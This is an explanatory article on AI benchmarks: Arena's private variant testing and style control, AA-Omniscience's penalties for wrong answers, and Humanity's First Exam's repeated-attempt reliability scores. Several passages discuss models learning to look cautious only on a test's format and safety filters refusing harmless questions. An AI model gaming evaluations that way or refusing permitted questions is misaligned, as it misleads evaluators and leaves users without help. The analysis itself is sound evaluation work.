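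Meta's 27 variants were presumably not equally good. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer will then be about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. New votes will remove the half due to luck, but the real half will remain. LMArena sees this selection as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. According to The Decoder, its operators told critics on X that optimising for the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing". This is a reasonable position if votes reflect what users need. If they don't, private testing efficiently selects for the wrong qualities, and more votes won't correct that.

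### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt visitors send to that model, so it collects more prompts by testing more variants in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and the two categories add up to 38.6%.

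Old prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see what a developer could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data from Arena battles. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

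| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, didn't improve. LMArena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not Chatbot Arena, so nobody has shown a gain of this size among human voters. The comparison with MMLU is also weaker evidence than it seems, because practice at open-ended conversation wouldn't necessarily help with multiple-choice questions, even if it made the model more useful. The experiment does show that data from the site helps a model do well on prompts like the site's own, which is enough to make unequal access to that data unfair to competitors.

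Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. These disappearances matter because users' prompts change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, and a model that left early never faced the newer mix. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final order. The simulated models had very uneven strengths, so this shows only that removing a model can change the ranking.

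### What the operators changed

The operators have fixed many of the problems with noise and disclosure. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 they limited the influence of very common prompts and gave more weight to rarer match-ups. In September they began discarding votes from people whose choices looked arbitrary, and marking the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on it after release.

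Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to go further by publishing every private score permanently and capping private testing, perhaps at three variants per developer at a time. Arena still reports private results only to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing. It lets all developers test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints". LMArena says this was always open to everyone and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. Letting every developer do this is fairer than letting only a few, but it still favours companies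 that can afford to build dozens of variants.

Arena also has more money at stake than it did as a research project. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. If its customers include the developers it ranks, as seems likely, Arena has a reason to keep those developers happy, though this is not evidence that it has altered any scores.

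### Separating style from substance

The operators had worried about voters' taste for long, well-formatted answers since before Maverick. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they introduced style control, which adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A wins = *β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*.

Here each *β* is the logarithm of a model's strength, *z* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, divided by their combined length, and *γ* measures how strongly length is associated with winning. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The *β*s then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

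Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249 per standard deviation, against 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point rating advantage. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

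The correction adjusts only for the features it measures. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added tone and emoji to those features, and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, but in the full calculation the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length.

It is also unclear how much of this is bias. Longer answers may win because they are more complete, in which case style control penalises something users rightly want. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined this using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. On the site's live leaderboard, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The researchers found no sign that adjusted rankings agree better with independent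 tests of capability, though many people would find the adjusted order more believable. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven tests, by amounts that could be due to chance.

Settling the question would take an experiment that changes an answer's presentation but not its content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Until somebody does, it seems sensible to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend and Arena does for text.

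### The leaderboard in late 2026

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.24 million votes on 427 models in its text ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. 凤凰网 reports that the tenth model that week had 1,501, so the leader would beat it in only about 54% of decisive votes. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,503 points, the same as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6.

The order was very different for other kinds of work. Claude Fable 5.2 came first in web development and in the ranking for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text but four in the top ten for web development. The gap between first and tenth was wider in web development than in text, at 81 points, which means the first model would be expected to beat the tenth 61% of the time. One likely reason is that a voter can see whether a web page works, whereas the strongest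 models' answers to everyday questions may all look fine. The two rankings have different prompts and probably different voters, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### What a vote measures

A vote records which answer a user preferred on first reading, usually before checking it and always before seeing the results of using it. In the French data, 89% of votes came after a single exchange. Bold text had a much weaker link with winning in longer conversations, where each standard deviation increase went with 3% higher odds of winning rather than 16%. Users choose whether to continue, so the length of the conversation may not be the cause.

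Voters generally read the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller site, open for four days around an AI research conference, that sometimes included an answer on the wrong topic as a check. Voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Even so, the organisers kept only 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes after applying filters that excluded people who hadn't had time to read both answers.

Noticing a plausible falsehood is much harder than noticing a change of subject, and there is little evidence on whether voters can do it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 cases in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two errors concerned health. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors.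 The sample is far too small to estimate how often voters miss errors, but it shows that a false answer can win. This is consistent with the preference for agreeable answers among Chatbot Arena voters who had made false claims about moral or personal matters.

A vote also has no consequences for the voter. Someone who asks about a rash and votes for the more reassuring answer has no way to report back on Arena a week later. Arena also doesn't record whether voters would rely on the answer, although another project, HUMAINE, collects voters' views on trust. Votes are still good evidence about clarity, tone and whether a model understood the request, all of which matter to users.

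Voters who know the subject can judge answers better. One user in the fact-checked sample, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it made something up. Since November 2025, LMArena has published a separate ranking that uses only the most expert-level prompts, about 5.5% of the total. This probably increases the share of voters who can recognise a mistake, but they also vote before acting on the answer.

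## AA-Omniscience: counting wrong answers against a model

Checking answers against a reference catches plausible falsehoods that voters miss, but most benchmarks don't discourage them, because they give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this scoring is a major reason language models keep making things up. Developers who train and select models for such scores should expect the models to guess.

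Kalai and colleagues explain separately how false answers arise. A model first learns by predicting text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which it could infer the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know them, but only if the scoring makes that better than guessing.

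Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and an abstention scores 0. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points if it answers. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). An evaluator who wants answers only when confidence exceeds some threshold *t* should therefore set

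*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to include the threshold so that a model can adjust to it. They also want mainstream benchmarks to change, because an extra test for hallucination has little influence if all the others still reward guessing.

The usual marking rule clearly rewards guessing. It is less certain how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from benchmarks, since the people who rate answers during training may also prefer confident ones.

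### How the test works

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently compares AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that an automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

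Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. They are instructed to give only the answer, or to make clear that they don't have it, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second AI model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about coal coke, for example, 24.8 is graded correct, 25 partially correct and 28.0 incorrect.

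If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above one half. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures roughly how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one.

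Suppose that out of 100 questions, model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong and abstains on 5, while model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 45. Accuracy favours A by 50% to 45%, but the net score favours B by 35 to 5, and the hallucination rates are 90% for A and 18% for B. Nearly half of A's answers are false, so most people would probably prefer B for anything important. B scores higher with any penalty above one-seventh of a point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%.

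One weakness is that the instructions don't state the size of the penalty, although Kalai and colleagues recommend stating it. A model that declines to answer when it is 60% sure has arguably followed the instructions, but it would have gained 0.2 points on average by answering. The net score therefore partly measures how a model interprets a vague request for caution.

### Results in late 2026

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% accuracy. The figures for the other models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the published ones.

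| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of answers given that are wrong* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57%* | 67 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65%* | 50% | 48 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | 4% |

Because the published figures are rounded, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Sampling error on the net scores is a little over one point, so chance could explain the order of Opus 5.5 and Argon, but the other gaps are too large for that.

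OpenAI's newest models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at max effort. Astra ranked second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it answered between about 65% and 79% of questions correctly and between about 12% and 20% incorrectly.

Effort settings can greatly change a model's hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium. Comparisons between companies are therefore somewhat imprecise, because one company's "high" may not match another's "max".

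Fable 5.2's result is also labeled "default fallback", meaning Anthropic's servers may pass requests flagged for safety to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5.1 this way, the fallback models produced about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests. Another model may therefore account for part of such a score, though probably a small part.

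### Why no single figure is enough

About 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gives are wrong, even though its hallucination rate is 57%. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which were 21% of the total for Fable 5.2 and 42% for Carbon. Fable 5.2 can presumably answer many of the questions in Carbon's larger group, so the two rates describe behaviour on different questions.

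A model's hallucination rate can therefore rise when it gets more questions right. Suppose Fable 5.2 gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If it instead answered one of those 9 correctly, its hallucination rate would go up from 57% to 60%, because the 12 errors would be divided by 20 questions instead of 21. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was higher than the 50% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but it could have risen without any increase in wrong answers. For example, if accuracy had risen from 60% to 70%, wrong answers would have fallen from 20 to 18 per 100.

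A very small model can also have a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Among the 2025 models whose size was public, larger ones tended to be more accurate, so LFM3-1.7B probably knows few of the answers and mostly declines. A hypothetical model that attempted only 20 of 1,000 questions and got 10 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 1%, even though half its answers were wrong.

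The net score is better, because a model has to get things right to score well. But a bold model and a cautious one still get the same score if the bold model's extra right answers equal its extra wrong ones. Fable 5.1 and the older Fable 5 both had a net score of about 43 on the original test. Fable 5.1 was more accurate (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Per 1,000 questions, it gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. A student who checks every answer might well prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who can't check should prefer Fable 5.

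It therefore seems best to report accuracy, the net score and the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis publishes the first two, and readers can work out the third from them, because accuracy minus the net score is the percentage of all questions answered wrongly.

Artificial Analysis uses a less convincing combination in its headline ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total weight and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. A model that refused every question would get the whole 5%. Fable 5.2 and Carbon each get about 10 index points from these two components together, although Fable 5.2 leads by 13 on the net score. In the example above, learning one more answer would lower Fable 5.2's total from 10.04 to 10.00. Using the net score itself would avoid this.

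Kalai and colleagues would probably also think 5% rather small. Another test in the same index, HLE-Diamond, still gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. There are some signs of change. Artificial Analysis' separate Decision Index, for models that make structured decisions, includes a multiple-choice test with an option to decline.

### The 2025 results and the revised questions

When AA-Omniscience came out, only 3 of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. The system that wrote the questions had tried them on leading models to make sure they were difficult, so the low scores were partly by design and don't mean that chatbots of the time were usually wrong.

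Google's models have changed the most since then. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which gives a net score of about 14. On a revised set of questions, Argon answers a slightly smaller share correctly but gives very few false answers. Much of the improvement in net score came from declining to answer, with little gain in knowledge.

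Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1, which has 3,000 private questions, drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrects ambiguous or mistaken ones, and adds new ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median change was only 0.6 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a few models must have lost much more than the rest.

The company also released a new public set for developers to use. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were lower by an average of 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis had chosen the public set to match the private one, and compared the scores before developers had had much chance to train on the public questions. The close match is therefore more useful as a baseline than as evidence that nobody had trained on them. If a later model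 does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on them.

### Scoring stated confidence

AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answers, not how sure it is. An evaluator can instead ask for a probability with each answer and compute the Brier score, which is the average of

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability of being right and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while one given with 50% confidence costs 0.25. A model gets the best expected score by stating its real confidence, so it gains nothing from exaggerating or from false modesty.

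To compute calibration error, the evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right, and averages the gaps. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, that group has a gap of 20 points. An assistant that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but it has a Brier score of 0.24. Another assistant might also be right 60% of the time overall, but state 90% confidence for half of its answers and 30% for the other half, and be right at those rates. It would have no calibration error either, but a better Brier score of 0.15, because its stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

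The Brier score can also be derived from penalties. Suppose that, at each threshold *t* from 0 to 1, the loss is *t* for each wrong answer given and 1 − *t* for each right answer withheld. These are the stakes implied by Kalai and colleagues' penalty, multiplied by 1 − *t*. The Brier score is exactly twice the average loss over all thresholds. An evaluator who uses it doesn't have to pick a threshold, but is choosing to treat all thresholds as equally important.

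Neither measure can replace accuracy. A model that gets every question wrong and gives each answer a 0% chance of being right has a perfect Brier score. Stated probabilities are also of limited use if people ignore or misread them, which depends on the users, not the scoring.

### Who sets the threshold?

Artificial Analysis made the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer this. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would have come fourth in 2025, and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one third, rather than one half.

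The choice of penalty affects which model scores highest. The table below shows the results above rescored with different penalties, using calculated numbers of wrong answers. The 1-point column gives the published scores.

| Model | No penalty | ½ point (*t* = 33%) | 1 point (*t* = 50%) | 3 points (*t* = 75%) | 9 points (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 73 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
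| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 56 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 57 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 47 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 has a clear lead up to a threshold of 50%. At 75% it is roughly tied with the two Gemini models, and at 90% Argon is well ahead. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Claude models, which might have abstained more if they had been told that an error would lose 9 points. Still, it shows how they behaved when told that abstaining was better than being wrong.

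An evaluator can reasonably say they don't know the right threshold, because no single threshold suits every use. Someone looking for quiz ideas can tolerate more errors than someone checking a drug dose. The practical solution is to publish scores at several thresholds, ideally from separate runs whose instructions each state the threshold. Weighting each error by the harm it could do would require judgments about consequences, which a test of factual recall doesn't provide.

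### Would users put up with it?

People may dislike an assistant that often declines to answer, but the abstention rate on this test is a poor guide to how often users would meet a refusal. Argon gave no definite right or wrong answer to about half the questions, which would be maddening in ordinary use, but these are specialist questions and the models had to answer from memory. An assistant with web access can look up what it doesn't know, and recognising a gap in its knowledge should help it decide when to search.

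There is also weak evidence that a model can be cautious on hard questions and still be popular. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking in November, ahead of Fable 5.2, despite guessing far less on AA-Omniscience. But Arena's visitors mostly ask other kinds of questions, so they may seldom have seen Carbon decline to answer.

The test is less fair to answers that fall between a firm claim and a refusal. Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, to which the correct answer is Carl Ginet. The sample response is that the model doesn't know, but that Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet could have proposed it. The grader is to mark this as not attempted, the same as a bare refusal, although it would give a user two good names to look up. Developers who optimise for this rule have no reason to preserve such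 hedges.

### Candour or just the test's threshold?

A model could also learn when to abstain on AA-Omniscience without becoming more candid elsewhere. Developers have a reason to train for this, because caution on the test can improve a model's place in a ranking that customers read. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. Keeping questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn to be cautious when it sees short factual questions with this particular instruction. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement offered the public questions to help developers build more reliable models, so some developers will probably practise on the format.

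The objection is stronger against the hallucination rate than against the net score. Any model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing more questions at random. Random refusals would lower the net score of every model in the tables above, because each gives more right answers than wrong ones and so would lose more right answers. To raise its net score by abstaining, a model has to pick out the questions it is likely to get wrong. Carbon had the correct answer to only 58% of the questions, but about 93% of the answers it gave were right, so it must be fairly good at this, at least for questions of this type.

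We can't tell from the published scores whether the skill carries over to a long conversation about someone's tax return. As a check, Kalai and colleagues suggest asking the same questions with several stated thresholds to see whether the model adjusts. A candid model should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises and get a larger share of them right. A model that has only adapted to a particular test would probably abstain at about the same rate each time. Evaluators could also leave out the request for caution, since users rarely include one.

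## Humanity's First Exam: getting easy questions right every time

AA-Omniscience uses specialist questions that most users would expect to be hard. Easy questions carry a different risk because people seldom check answers they expect to be right. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that measures whether a model gets easy questions right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes the test's design and reports results for 18 models.

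The exam has 544 prompts. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Others involve sorting a list, doing a simple sum or obeying a formatting rule. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered each prompt six times, without web search or other tools.

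Google DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that they are harder to train on. It is also running a public contest until 15 December to find more everyday questions that leading models get wrong, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

### Passing once and passing every time

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, which requires only one success in *k* attempts. This makes sense when software can run several candidate programs and pick one that works. The measure is less suitable for customer service, because if an assistant mishandles a refund, the customer gains nothing from three other attempts that would have succeeded.

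*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, which requires all *k* attempts at a task to succeed. In its test, a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, another model plays the customer, and software checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was below 25%.

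Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in *c* of *n* attempts. The estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Humanity's First Exam uses *n* = 6 and *k* = 4. A model that is right three times out of six has a pass@4 of 100%, since any four of its attempts must include a right one, and a pass^4 of 0%. If it is right five times, its pass^4 is one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts avoid the wrong one.

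The main score, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 of the four prompts in a family. It estimates the chance that a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each prompt. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of those 16 is right. Family pass^4 is so strict that one wrong answer among the 24 a model gives to a family cuts it from 100% to 33%.

Small error rates compound quickly over 16 attempts. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time would get all 16 right about 85% of the time (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85). At 95% accuracy, that falls to about 44%.

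### What the models scored

The table shows some of the results, with each model at its highest tested effort setting. The last column gives what the family score would be if every attempt had the same chance of failing, independently of the others.

| Model | Single attempts (pass@1) | Same prompt, four times (pass^4) | Whole family (family pass^4) | Family score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
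| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | under 1% |

The family scores have margins of error of roughly four to eight points, so chance could explain the order of some neighbouring scores, but not the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5.

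That gap is 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on families, but the stricter family score mostly shows the same difference on a larger scale. Opus 5.5 makes four times as many errors as Astra on single attempts and fails about five times as many families. The stricter score also barely changes the ranking. If Kelly and colleagues ranked the 18 models by single attempts instead, only two neighbouring pairs would swap places, apart from one tie.

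The family score is most useful when one mistake spoils a whole job. Rojas points out that a model with 96–98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step fails more than half of 23-step tasks. The single-attempt figure matters more to someone who asks a single question.

### Constant and occasional failures

Every model scored much higher on families than it would have if its errors were independent, because errors are concentrated on particular prompts. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts a model failed all six times, and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

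Astra is already very consistent, and most of its errors come from prompts it gets wrong every time. Its published averages imply that it failed about eleven prompts on every attempt and that these account for about nine-tenths of its wrong answers.

This makes it harder to accept the claim by Kelly and colleagues that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability. Their evidence is that the top models score 99.3–100% on family pass@4, but a model that always solved one prompt in a family and never solved the other three would also score 100%. Comparing repeated attempts at the same prompt is fairer. The gap between passing at least once in four attempts and passing all four is only 0.4 points for Astra and 6.4 for Opus 5.5, compared with 7.6 and 36.2 on the paper's headline "Family Reliability Gap".

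Kelly and colleagues have good evidence that the models don't lack a whole skill. Failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing the others in its family, and among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had just one troublesome prompt. Often it was the same prompt for different companies' models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. It drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts drew 11 in total. The researchers had checked that prompt for ambiguity, but no human raters had tried to solve it, so it may just be harder than the others.

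Consistent and occasional failures affect users differently. Two assistants could each be right 97% of the time, one because it always fails the same 3% of prompts and the other because it has a 3% chance of failing any prompt. If the first assistant's bad prompts are scattered at random, it will pass 89% of families and the second will pass 61%. Yet a user of the second could ask three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99.7% of the time. Asking the first assistant again would repeat the mistake, and the user might take the repetition as confirmation. The first assistant gets the higher family score, but it isn't obvious that users should prefer it.

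### Mostly a problem with pictures

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The share of visual errors is high partly because 58% of the prompts include images, but the top nine models also did worse on families with images (64–89%) than on text-only ones (83–97%). In more than half of the counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

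People and models find different things difficult. On the candidate prompts, human raters were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). On the final set, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical tasks. This difference could easily mislead users, because someone who sees an assistant solve a logic puzzle that they found hard may reasonably assume that it can count the keys on a ring.

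More reasoning helps with text but does little for vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score only went from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all tasks, higher effort raised Astra's family score from 74.3% to 92.4%, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings. At low effort, Neon leads and Astra is third. A user whose product runs Astra at low effort will therefore get a noticeably less reliable assistant than the headline score suggests.

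### Are the questions fair?

The exam overrepresents questions that models get wrong, so it is not a representative sample of what people ask. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they applied a similar rule to variants with two more models. We therefore can't infer much from Astra's 7.6% failure rate on these families about how often it would fail on ordinary easy questions, though that rate is presumably lower.

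The choice of calibration models may also have affected the ranking, since three of the seven were Google's, three were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the prompts would be somewhat biased against Gemini and Claude. The paper doesn't test for this. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so filtering with the calibration models couldn't target them specifically. But the researchers also used answers from evaluated models when they audited the questions and cut each family from five prompts to four. If the audit flagged none of a family's prompts, they dropped a redundant one that models passed most often, which probably made the exam slightly harder for the models it ranks.

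Faulty questions are another concern, since a single wrong answer key can make a model fail a whole family and lose 0.7 points. Humanity's First Exam discarded 115 of 251 families for ambiguity, incorrect reference answers or similar problems, so unambiguous easy questions are evidently hard to write. Reassuringly, a later audit flagged only about 3% of the remaining answers marked wrong as possibly right.

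Refusals count as failures too. Safety filters blocked answers only from Anthropic's models, including 1.6% of attempts by Opus 5.5. Counting every refusal and every other failure to produce an answer as correct would raise Opus 5.5's family score from 63.0% to 67.4%, and Fable 5.2's from 73.7% to 76.9%. Kelly and colleagues say that models shouldn't refuse harmless questions, which seems right. But the exam scores a refusal the same as a confident miscount, even though a user can at least see a refusal and look elsewhere.

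Humanity's First Exam also gives no credit for admitting doubt. When Anthropic's models failed a prompt, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. This might be useful candour, or the models might hedge just as much when they are right. Kelly and colleagues didn't label correct answers this way, so we can't tell. Astra's success on the exam doesn't show that it is candid on hard questions, given its 59% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

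### Would people pass?

Four people independently tried each original prompt, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the 136 prompts in the final exam, they gave 494 right answers out of 544, or 90.8%. This is slightly below Opus 5.5's rate on single attempts, and the final exam kept only prompts that at least three of the four people solved. On the full set of 315 candidate prompts, people were right 80.3% of the time.

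If people had a 90.8% chance of success on each of 16 independent attempts, they would pass only about 21% of families (0.908^16 ≈ 0.21). Every model in the table except Flash-Lite scored far higher than 21%.

This comparison is only illustrative, because no human made 16 attempts or tried the variants. Human errors are unlikely to be independent, since a careful person might pass almost every family while a careless one failed most of them. The same calculation, which assumes independence, would have given Astra 70%, but it scored 92.4%. People also remember a question when they see it again, whereas a model starts afresh each time. But boredom could make people worse by the sixteenth attempt.

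The human results weaken the idea that people would always get these questions right. Kelly and colleagues partly address this by looking only at the 86 families whose original prompt all four people solved. The models did no better on those, so their failures don't just reflect prompts that people also find difficult.

### The same question on different days

Humanity's First Exam measures consistency between attempts, but assistants also change over time as sources change and companies update their models. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is testing this with questions about public life. For its first report, published in October 2026, it asked leading chatbots (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) the same questions every day for ten weeks.

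Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the repeated answers by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question. The answers don't have to match exactly, so a person has to judge which differences matter.

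The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. They were clearly inconsistent in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Several models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current.

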